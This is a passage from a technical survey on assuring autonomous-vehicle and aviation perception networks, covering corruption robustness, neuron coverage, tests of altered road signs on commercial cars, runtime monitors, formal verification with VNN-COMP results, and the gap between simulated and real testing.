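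Newer detectors do better. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports an mAP of 74.9 on clean nuScenes data and 68.5 under corruption, a loss of 8.55%, although it counts 20 types of corruption rather than 27. Its score under corruption equals BEVFusion's score on clean data. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still uses all 27 types as its benchmark.

Training on degraded data helps too, although Dong and colleagues had found little benefit from the methods they tried. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), it raised one lidar detector's corrupted AP on KITTI from 62.17 to 67.10. A second detector's corrupted AP for pedestrians on another dataset fell slightly, from 4.19 to 3.87 out of 100, so that detector was close to useless for pedestrians both before and after the training.

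*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes a detector whose developers removed either the camera or the lidar data from half of its training examples. The tests included a complete lidar blackout. Such training makes the benchmark easier to pass without necessarily preparing the detector for other faults. A good result shows that the detector can handle a missing sensor, but is weaker evidence that it can handle one that keeps sending data half a second late. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a competition among 143 teams, lists handling several simultaneous changes in conditions as an open problem.

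### Why neuron coverage disappointed

A search for failures needs a way to tell whether a new image exercises the network differently from earlier ones. For this purpose, *DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image.

Neuron coverage was meant to do for networks what code coverage does for software, by revealing responses that no test had produced. It is at least harder to achieve than code coverage. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

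Researchers soon refined the measure. In k-multisection coverage, the tester records the range of each neuron's values during training and divides it into k equal sections. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 and k is 5, test images that produce the values 1, 3, 3.5 and 9 cover three of its five sections. A value of 12 is outside the training range, so it counts towards a separate measure, boundary coverage. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), Usman, Sun and colleagues put six such measures into one tool and tried them on networks including TaxiNet, which helps steer a taxiing aircraft.

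The analogy with software is weak, however. Each neuron contributes to many outputs, and its effect depends on the activity of thousands of others, so activating it once tests very little. An image of random noise can also activate new neurons without resembling anything a camera would record.

Experiments supported these doubts. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports its main finding in its title. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested coverage more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), by generating test images with and without a reward for higher coverage. Rewarding coverage tended to produce fewer failures, less natural images, and wrong answers concentrated in fewer classes. A team that aimed for higher coverage could therefore end up with a worse test set.

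No single measure has replaced neuron coverage. Surprise adequacy measures how unlike the training data a test image is, judged by the network's internal response. Engineers can also count combinations of conditions from the operational design domain, as in the stop-sign example, or measure errors under graded corruption. Both of these involve fog, distance or missed objects, which a safety engineer can connect to a hazard. Work on neuron coverage continues, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still starts from the comparison with code. Engineers may find something worth testing when coverage is low, but they can't use high coverage to support a claim about how often a detector fails.

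### Altered signs on commercial cars

Laboratory studies have repeatedly shown that physical changes to a road sign can hide it from a detector, but until recently few researchers had checked whether this worked on cars on the market. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attack methods on four 2023 or 2024 cars from popular brands. The tests used stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, and each was repeated three times.

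Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 had no effect in any run and the other two worked every time. Both of those hid a stop sign from the same car, which still recognised all the altered speed-limit signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies, which had tested how well the methods carried over from one laboratory model to another. For the two methods that worked, those studies had reported success rates of only 18.9% and 46.1%, so the laboratory results overstated the risk to most cars and understated it for the one that missed the stop signs.

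Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs explains much of the difference. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after testers had shown it for one second and then hidden it for a minute, and cleared it only on driving past the spot. If an altered sign goes undetected in the first half of the frames but is detected in the second half, a frame-by-frame score would record 50% success for the attack, but the car would still have the sign in memory. Memory makes false detections of phantom signs more serious, because a single one can persist until the car passes the spot.

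Their own results do not fit this explanation well. The only car without such a memory recognised every altered sign, and the car that missed the stop signs had such a memory. The memory could still matter in the other two cars, but differences between the detectors must also play a part.

The cars also faced easy conditions, driving at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. A stop sign counted as recognised if the display showed it at any time before the car passed, which could be too late to brake at normal speeds. A combination that never worked in its three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they treat one car as representative of every model its brand sells.

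For a safety case, the study supports testing the finished vehicle with tampered or damaged signs, because a laboratory test of the detector can reveal a weakness without establishing whether the car has it.

### How a runtime monitor works

Cars keep encountering unfamiliar inputs after they have been tested and sold. A runtime monitor has to detect these inputs without the correct answer to compare against, so it relies on indirect signs of a problem.

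One common monitoring method measures how far each new image lies from the training images in feature space. Features are the long list of numbers a detector computes from an image before it produces its boxes, and similar images usually have similar features. The simplest version stores only the lowest and highest value of each feature. If a feature always lay between 2 and 7 when the detector was right, a value of 9 raises an alarm.

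Another method, which SMIRK's novelty detector uses, relies on reconstruction error: a second network usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly.

Monitors can also compare sensors. If the lidar reports a solid object 30 metres ahead and the camera-based detector reports an empty road, one of them is wrong. The comparison does not show which, and it fails if spray blinds both. Monitors can check successive frames for objects that vanish and return, or whose label changes from "cyclist" to "lorry". This can reveal a gap in detection, but not a pedestrian whom the detector never found.

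That last kind of error is the hardest for many monitors to catch. A monitor that examines the features of each reported box has nothing to check when the detector reports no box. A landing aircraft can raise an alarm when it detects no runway, because there should be one ahead, but a car can't raise an alarm whenever it detects no pedestrians, since most roads have nobody on them.

### The price of false alarms

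At 20 frames a second, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate raises one false alarm every second on average, too often for a car to brake or hand over to its driver each time.

Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every seven minutes if frames were independent. But low sun may set off the monitor in every frame for as long as the car drives west, and waiting for the third frame delays the response to a real problem. A monitor that acts on single frames would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 72 million frames to raise only one false alarm in 1,000 hours.

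When errors are rare, most of a monitor's alarms are false. Suppose a detector makes a dangerous error in one frame in 1,000, and a monitor flags 95% of those frames and 5% of the rest. In a million frames, it raises 950 justified alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are justified. Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the monitor then catches fewer errors.

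### Novelty and error

Researchers often test a monitor on out-of-distribution detection by mixing familiar images with images from another source and counting how many it sorts correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should instead score a monitor by the network errors it catches and the correct answers it rejects. Their reason is that only the network's errors cause harm, and a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

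They first point out that nobody can say exactly when an input counts as novel. One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary images correctly, and 80.4% when they doubled the brightness. A monitor that rejected all the brighter images as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

They then simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the known source of each image, and tested it on 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two networks each. When the images showed classes of object that the network had never learned, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It did worse on images with altered brightness, blur or deliberate interference. Ranking six real monitors by how well they detected novelty gave a different order from ranking them by how well they caught errors.

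The 7% probably understates the problem, because novel images make up a far larger share of such test sets than of the images a car's camera records on the road. On a set of 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 images of unknown objects, the network with 93.7% accuracy would get 630 of the familiar images and all 10,000 of the unknown objects wrong, so a perfect novelty detector would catch 94% of its errors. If only one image in 100 showed an unknown object, the same detector would catch about 14%.

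Guérin and colleagues also propose fitting a monitor only to the training images that the network gets right. Developers usually fit it to all of them, which teaches the monitor to accept errors. The change raised the average share of errors caught by one type of monitor from 75% to 77%, with no noticeable increase in the proportion of its alarms that were false. The argument also applies to road scenes, but the numbers do not, because all these experiments used small images with one object each.

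Later researchers have largely accepted the criterion. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones. The remaining disagreement is about whether to monitor novelty separately. A safety engineer may want to reject an image from outside the tested conditions even if the detector is right, because no test result supports relying on the detector in those conditions.

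### Three monitors on the approach to a runway

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier, Guérin and colleagues keep both kinds of monitor but score them all by errors. They trained a small YOLO model to find runways in synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The model made an error on 20.2% of them under a strict rule that required an IoU of 0.7.

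Three monitors then checked each image in turn. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the operational design domain. The second compared four properties of the image, such as brightness, with the training data. The third checked the detector's internal features. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the errors that a system would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random. All figures are percentages of the 2,212 images.

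| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Internal features | 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

The three together catch nearly half of the errors, but they also reject many images. Among the images that all three accept, the detector is still wrong 17.7% of the time, down from 20.2%. The check on internal features catches about twice as many errors as random rejection would, while the other two hardly beat chance on this test. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

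The ranking reversed on degraded images. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. The check on image properties caught all of these errors, but only because it rejected every image. The check on internal features caught only 4.7 of the 81.6 percentage points. In the thickest fog, the check on image properties caught nearly all the errors but also rejected 94% of the images that the detector had handled correctly. That many rejections may be acceptable if thick fog is rare and the pilot can land without the system.

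The check on image properties did badly on one corruption, a blur like frost on the lens. At medium severity, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the check caught only 6.0 of those 38.6 percentage points. The blur made the runway hard to find without changing the four properties enough to raise an alarm. A monitor can therefore look excellent or nearly useless depending on which corruption the tester picks.

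### The monitor's place in the safety case

A safety case usually claims that a system is safe within stated conditions, so someone has to show that the system will recognise when those conditions no longer hold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, covers this task across a system's whole life.

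Hodge and colleagues want the requirements to set a measurable target, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than ask for a "robust" monitor. While preparing the data, engineers can use the monitor's techniques to find mislabelled images and gaps in coverage. During verification, they can use them to find conditions in which the model is unreliable, then fix the problem or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain. In operation, the monitor is meant to detect sudden problems, such as a failed light in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as crops growing taller around a farm robot. Engineers can also use its logs to find assumptions in the safety case that have become false.

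Every alarm needs a planned response. The system might slow down, switch to a simpler fallback or call a person, and a series of alarms might lead to retraining. The safety case has to show that the response is safe, since stopping in a motorway lane may be more dangerous than continuing with a detector that may be unreliable.

The review also warns against treating a monitor's accuracy as a measure of safety, because a monitor that is right 99% of the time may still miss the errors that cause crashes. Safety also depends on how independent the monitor is of the network it checks. Some monitors are part of that network, which saves computing time but means that one fault can disable both. A separate monitor avoids this, but it may have been trained on the same images, with the same gaps.

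A team that wants credit for a monitor therefore has to test it on the detector's errors. Suppose the detector misses one sign in 100 and the monitor catches 90% of novel images. The team cannot claim that only one sign in 1,000 gets past both, because the 90% was measured on novel images rather than missed signs. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of missed signs, the team needs 29 independent misses, and the monitor must flag all of them. The detector will make different errors after retraining, so the team will have to collect a new set of misses.

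## Formal proofs about perception networks

A formal proof establishes that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a defined set, whereas tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. For example, a proof might show that a classifier still reports "stop sign" when the camera adds any small amount of noise to a particular picture. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It may instead find a counterexample, which is an input in the set that violates the property, or run out of time. Like a test result, a proof no longer applies once developers retrain the network.

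### Bounding a small network by hand

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

y = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5).

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of two pixels, recorded as 0.5 and 0.2. The network reports a sign whenever y is positive. If noise can shift each pixel by up to 0.1, x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3].

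The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

- 2x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.
- x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0 and 0.4.
- Neither can be negative, so the ReLUs change nothing, and y lies between 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and 1.1 − 0 = 1.1.

The noise therefore cannot make the network miss the sign. But the true minimum of y is 0.3, so the bound of 0.1 is loose. The first unit reaches 0.5 only when x₁ is 0.4, and the second reaches 0.4 only when x₁ is 0.6. Interval propagation combines these two values even though they cannot occur together. In a deep network, the resulting gaps grow from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

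Linear relaxation avoids much of this by bounding each unit with a linear expression in the inputs. In this example, each ReLU is linear over the input range, so the network reduces to y = x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, which has a minimum of exactly 0.3.

The problem is harder when a unit's input can be either positive or negative. If the noise can reach 0.15, the second unit's input, b = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, ranges from −0.1 to 0.5. Over that range, ReLU(b) never exceeds the straight line (5/6)(b + 0.1). Substituting the line for the ReLU gives y ≥ (7/6)x₁ − (11/6)x₂ + 1/3, which is never below 0.1.

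Branch-and-bound removes the remaining gap by treating the two cases separately. If b is at least zero, y = x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.15. If b is negative, y = 2x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.35.

| Method | Guaranteed minimum of y, noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Linear relaxation with branch-and-bound | 0.30 | 0.15 |
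| True minimum | 0.30 | 0.15 |

With the larger noise, interval propagation cannot prove a property that is true. Branch-and-bound can in principle always determine whether the property holds for a ReLU network, but 30 units that might each be on or off have more than a billion combinations. Verifiers therefore split only where the bounds are too loose, and they still often run out of time.

### What verifiers could solve in 2026

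Research groups compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and runs on a graphics processor.

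Nearly a third of the problems concerned small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Its results on some other networks were more mixed:

| Network | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
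| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Reduced YOLO detector | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace network (extended track) | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Verifiers had 100 seconds per problem for the small photographs and 480 seconds for the traffic signs. The organisers of several benchmarks had removed the easy cases, so the percentages are not estimates of the share of ordinary images a verifier could handle.

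The YOLO problems are the closest to a car's detector. The network receives a 52 by 52 pixel colour image; a 1920 by 1080 colour frame has about 770 times as many input values. The verifier must show that, under any permitted noise, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. Such a proof does not rule out phantom boxes. The designers also replaced YOLO's main network with a much smaller one and trained it on deliberately disturbed images.

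The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has 138 million weights, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow only one pixel to change. The traffic-sign networks have fewer than two million, and the best one classifies 96% of German test images correctly. No tool proved any of their properties, even when each pixel value could change by only 1. These networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1, which saves computing power but makes their output change abruptly.

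Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One benchmark uses classifiers that sort 32 by 32 pixel photographs into ten classes. A standard-width network trained to withstand changes of up to 2 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would still be classified correctly under any such change. For changes of up to 8, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

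### Trusting the verifier

Verifiers also contain bugs. In 2026, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Nobody produced a counterexample, so the organisers gave it full marks. But the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could have earned the same score.

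Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a better check on verifiers, a benchmark in which every problem had a counterexample that was hard to find. Any reported proof therefore pointed to a bug in the verifier.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a car's computer rounds every number. A proof with a margin of 0.1 will probably still hold, while one with a margin of 0.00001 may not.

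Ideally, a safety engineer would receive a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, and the organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. Requiring them would also help with tools whose code nobody has reviewed line by line. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a verifier that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 3,108 problems with no wrong answers.

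### Which images to include

Most image proofs use a pixel-noise ball, the set of all images in which each pixel differs from a recorded image by at most a fixed amount. A verifier can take this set as input in the form of a list of intervals, like those for x₁ and x₂. Nobody can write a similar list for "every image containing a pedestrian", because nobody can fully define a pedestrian, or even a leg, in terms of pixels.

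A robustness proof of this kind therefore covers only small changes to one recorded image. If a verifier proves robustness for 950 of 1,000 test images, the 95% is still a test score, though with a stricter pass criterion, and how well it predicts results on new images depends on how the test images were sampled. The proof also doesn't show that the network's output on the original image is correct. If a detector misses a pedestrian in that image, a verifier may prove that it still misses the pedestrian under any permitted noise.

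The ball is also a poor model of real changes to an image. Suppose a camera turns slightly and a black-and-white sign shifts by one pixel. Some pixels at the sign's edges change from black to white, so a ball that includes the shifted image must allow every pixel to take any value. That ball includes every possible image, and no useful property holds for all of them.

### Haze and camera movement

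Engineers can describe some real changes with a few numbers instead. In a simple model of haze, each pixel becomes (1 − h) × original + h × fog colour, where h runs from 0 to 1. At h = 0.5, a pixel with brightness 40 in fog of brightness 200 becomes 120. That is a large change, but h alone determines it for every pixel, so the verifier has one unknown instead of thousands. *DeepCert* (2021) applies proofs and tests to haze, blur and contrast changes in traffic-sign images, and the haze limit in the stop-sign example comes from its method. The proofs cover only the haze formula, so the team still has to show that real fog looks similar.

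Camera movement requires more geometry. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) consider flat objects such as signs, road markings and runways. For each pixel in the new view, a formula gives the matching point in the original image. They sample the pixel's brightness at several camera angles and fit straight-line bounds to the samples. They then calculate how far the brightness could fall outside these bounds between samples, and move the bounds outwards by that amount.

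For example, suppose a pixel's brightness is 100 at one angle and 110 at an angle one degree away, and cannot change by more than 50 per degree. Its highest possible value in between is (100 + 110)/2 + 50/2 = 130. If a sample taken halfway between has a brightness of 105, that limit drops to 120.

The method assumes that nothing blocks the view and that the engineers know the lens distortion. Durand and colleagues used it to show that some VNN-COMP networks are vulnerable to camera movement, as is a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible. The classifier used images from *LARD* (2023), a public dataset of runways seen during approach and landing, with each image reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. *LARD 2.0* (2026) updated the dataset.

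Researchers have turned to statistical guarantees for full-size runway detectors. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies conformal prediction to two YOLO models. In the basic form of this method, engineers run the detector on a set of calibration images and measure how much each predicted box would have to grow to cover the true runway. With 99 images, they add the 95th smallest of these margins to every future box. The enlarged box covers the runway with a probability of at least 95% if the new image comes from the same conditions as the calibration images. This guarantee is weaker than a proof for every image, but it works on a detector of practical size.

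### A generated camera for a taxiing aircraft

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) tried to prove a property of a taxiing aircraft's whole journey. A neural network steers the aircraft using camera images. They trained a second network to generate such images from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent other variation in the scene. Joining the two networks gives a single network with only these four inputs, which a verifier can handle.

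*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a proof that divides the possible starting states into a 128 by 128 grid of cells. For each cell, the verifier bounds the steering command over all the images the generator can produce. It then uses equations for the aircraft's motion to calculate which states the aircraft can reach next, and repeats the process. The aircraft stays on the runway if no reachable state lies outside it.

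To make this possible, Katz and colleagues had to simplify the problem. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), they reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16, which cut the input from 216,000 values to 128. They also replaced their first image generator with a smaller network that imitated it. Verifiers have since become much faster, and nine tools in the 2026 competition solved all 60 problems based on this taxiing system.

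The main problem is that the proof covers only generated images, and faster verifiers do not solve this. If the generator never produces a wet runway or another aircraft's shadow, the proof does not apply to them. Extending the proofs to other tasks has also been slow. *Stochastic World Models* still describes emergency braking, its other benchmark, as an open problem.

### Replacing images with measured errors

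Another approach leaves images out of the proof. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, treat the camera and network as a source of errors whose frequency depends on where the vehicle is. Their method has three steps:

1. They divide the vehicle's possible states into tiles, record many position estimates in each tile and calculate a confidence interval for how often each error occurs. If an error occurs 10 times in 200 estimates, a standard 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%.
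2. A program called a model checker assumes the worst error rates within these intervals and calculates the lowest possible probability that the vehicle completes its task safely.
3. They collect new data in the environment where the vehicle will operate, and estimate the probability that its true error rates lie within the original intervals.

The result is a nested guarantee. For example, an engineer might be 90% confident that the intervals fit the new environment and, if they do fit, know that at least 99% of journeys will be safe.

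The examples are still far from a real vehicle. In the first, a simulated agent moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. The model checker guaranteed success in at least 69% of runs from the usual starting point, while the agent succeeded in every test run under normal conditions. Much of this gap comes from the tiles. In one comparison, shrinking them from 0.8 to 0.75 units raised the guaranteed success rate from 6.7% to 69.5% for the same agent. In the second example, a network estimates a toy car's position from images as the car climbs a hill. The 99.9% guarantee applies to starts with the car already near the top and moving at or close to full speed.

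The validation step gave 65% to 78% confidence under normal conditions and zero for every large shift in the sensor error. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not clearly classify them. They report the median confidence over all tiles, so the intervals may fit poorly in up to half of the tiles. Their theorem uses the worst-case value, which is often very low because some tiles have little data.

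### Claims that a proof can support

Proofs are most useful for networks with a few meaningful inputs. The ACAS Xu networks turn five numbers about two aircraft into turning advice, so engineers can state a rule for a whole range of encounters. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu verification problems in under two minutes each, while the original attempts took up to several days and left some unfinished. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, and seven tools solved all 62 problems for those networks. In a car, the comparable components come after the detector and use data from the object database.

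A proof can also support a conditional claim about the vehicle, such as "the aircraft stays on the runway if the estimated position is never wrong by more than a metre". The one-metre limit then becomes a requirement that the team has to test the perception function against. Deriving the pass mark this way is sounder than choosing a round number.

For the detector, a team can currently claim that a small network withstands a defined amount of noise, haze or camera movement applied to particular recorded images. The team also has to argue that the noise model matches the camera and that the images represent the operational design domain. Counterexamples are useful even without a proof, since each is a specific failure developers can investigate.

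Nobody can currently prove that a full-size detector finds 99.5% of stop signs, because nobody has mathematically described the signs and streets this claim covers.

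## Simulation, test tracks and flight tests

Engineers also run closed-loop tests of the complete system, because nobody can describe every street for a verifier. These tests range from running altered recordings on a computer to driving a car on a public road, and each kind replaces different parts of the world with a model.

### What is real in each test

| Test | What is real | What is modelled |
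|---|---|---|
| Log replay with changes | Recorded road, traffic and sensor data | Every view from off the recorded path, and other drivers' reactions |
| Full simulation (software in the loop) | The driving software | Road, weather, traffic, sensors and vehicle |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and the car's computer | Usually the sensor input, the traffic and the car's motion |
| Vehicle in the loop | The car, with its brakes and steering | Some or all of the surroundings |
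| Test track | The car, its sensors and the road | Pedestrians and other cars, usually as dummies on a fixed path |
| Supervised operation | Everything, until the supervisor steps in | What would have happened otherwise |

Log replay becomes a simulation as soon as the software behaves differently from the recorded driver. If the software brakes earlier, the next recorded image comes from a place the car would not have reached yet, so a program has to generate a new image. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise that scores short plans from synthetic views. These scores correlated strongly with those from full closed-loop runs.

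Hardware-in-the-loop testing reveals timing faults. If the car's computer takes 100 milliseconds longer than the developers' machines, a car at 60 km/h travels another 1.7 metres before it reacts. But testers often feed images straight into the computer, which leaves out the lens and the camera chip. For this reason, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, describes tests by which parts are real and which are simulated, rather than relying on the usual labels. It records this separately for the scenario, the other road users, the perception input, the localization, the vehicle's motion and the control computer.

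A simulator can mislead engineers in two ways. It causes false confidence if the system passes in simulation but fails on the road, and false alarms if failures in simulation never occur in reality. False confidence is more dangerous because it can put an unsafe car on the road, while false alarms waste engineers' time.

### Why perception is hard to simulate

A real camera image contains noise, lens flare, motion blur and traces of compression. A rendered road may repeat the same patch of asphalt every few metres and have edges that are too sharp. People ignore such differences, but a neural network may have learned to use these details. A simulated pedestrian may be easier to detect than a real one because the image is crisp, or harder because the skin or clothing looks odd, so engineers cannot correct for the difference with a fixed margin.

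Better graphics solve only part of the problem. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes simulators that trace the paths of light to produce photorealistic images, but finds that simulators often idealise their sensors and leave out effects such as delay. Lidar is also hard to simulate because wet roads, dark paint and spray change how much of the laser pulse returns. Engineers can avoid these problems when testing a planner by giving it a list of objects directly, but this doesn't test perception.

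### The same test in both worlds

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, measured the difference with the kind of radio-controlled car and 11-metre track that they later used to study offline testing. They matched the simulated camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real one. Three steering networks then drove one lap in each world under 19 types of image corruption at five strengths, which gives 285 pairs of runs. The totals for the three networks were:

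| Outcome | Simulation | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 |
| Left the track but recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the track for good | 152 | 191 |

The outcome was equally severe in simulation and on the physical car in 58% of the pairs, worse on the physical car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. In a further analysis of 86 runs that succeeded in simulation, 25 failed on the physical car.

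This simulator predicted the effect of added noise fairly well but underestimated the effect of changes to brightness, contrast or colour saturation. With noise, the car left the track for good in 39 of 60 simulated runs and 41 of 60 physical ones. With the other changes, it did so in 21 of 45 simulated runs and 36 of 45 physical ones.

Deliberate attacks on the images showed the opposite pattern. In 16 of 36 pairs of runs, the results were worse in simulation, and in none were they worse on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues conclude that simulation is enough for such tests, though they tried only one attack method.

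They also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the physical car. They ran each network many times on the same image with some of its units randomly switched off, and used the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the passes would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures. The four missed failures are 5% of all 86 runs, which is the figure they report, but 16% of the failures.

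Stocco and colleagues trained each network separately for each world, on 30 laps driven there. The two cars therefore did not run identical software, and some of the gap between them may come from the training. A manufacturer would need to run the production network, with the same weights, in both worlds.

Mixing real and virtual elements can narrow the gap between simulation and reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared software-only simulation and mixed reality against a real vehicle. Mixed reality came closer to the real camera and lidar input. With obstacles centred in view and 40 to 120 centimetres away, the camera IoU stayed above 0.73 and the lidar error below 6 centimetres. With two obstacles, the IoU fell to 0.29 and the lidar error rose to 14 centimetres.

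### Reconstructed and generated scenes

Newer simulators build their images from recordings. In neural reconstruction, software learns a three-dimensional model of a recorded street and renders it from new positions. Generative models produce streets that nobody has recorded. Images from both methods can look convincing, which makes it more important to measure how a perception network responds to them.

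*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compared the drivable areas that one network marked in 96 real images and in synthetic versions of the same scenes from ten image generators. The generator whose images came closest to their targets had the lowest average intersection over union (IoU) between the areas marked in the real and synthetic images, at 0.38. A generator that produced visibly broken images had the highest, at 0.58.

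The result shows that a high image-similarity score is no substitute for comparing the network's outputs. It does not mean that broken images are better for testing, because the network may mark a typical road shape when it cannot make out the scene. The targets were also images from an older simulator, not the photographs, so a generator could match its target closely and still produce images unlike a real camera's.

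Safaei and colleagues also checked whether a network used the same parts of both images. They searched for a small change to each image that would shift the output by a set amount, then compared the locations of those changes. In 60 further image pairs from two other scenes, how closely the outputs agreed had almost no correlation with how closely the locations matched (−0.07 to −0.02 for the three networks). A steering network could therefore give the same angle for both images while relying on lane markings in one and the sky in the other. The method is still unsettled, because a second way of locating the decisive parts ranked the generators differently for two of the three networks.

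Other groups compare detections. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) reconstructs a scene from the front camera alone, renders the view from the front-left camera, and compares a detector's output on that rendering with its output on the real front-left image. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) took detectors trained on real data and ran them on its generated frames. One reached an mAP of nearly 70%, and all had an NDS above 76%. Averages like these can hide a mismatch, since a detector could score 70% on both real and generated frames while missing different cars in each.

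*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) uses reconstructed streets for closed-loop crash tests modelled on those of Euro NCAP, the European consumer test programme. A system gets 5 points for avoiding the collision. Otherwise it gets up to 4, depending on how much it reduces the impact speed, so halving the speed earns 2.

Later papers report very different results on the same benchmark. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports that the end-to-end network SparseDrive collided in 52.7% of runs before retraining, while *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports 28.0%. Retraining on generated scenes lowered the second figure to 12.2%, a smaller change than the gap between the two starting rates. Collision rates from this benchmark are therefore meaningful only when compared with others from the same set-up.

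The benchmark also covers few places. According to *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), its 20 test sequences come from 14 recorded scenes, so 2,439 runs through them provide far less independent evidence than the same number of runs through separate scenes would. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) describes a faulty model that scored above 4 points because it drove off the road and never encountered the hazards.

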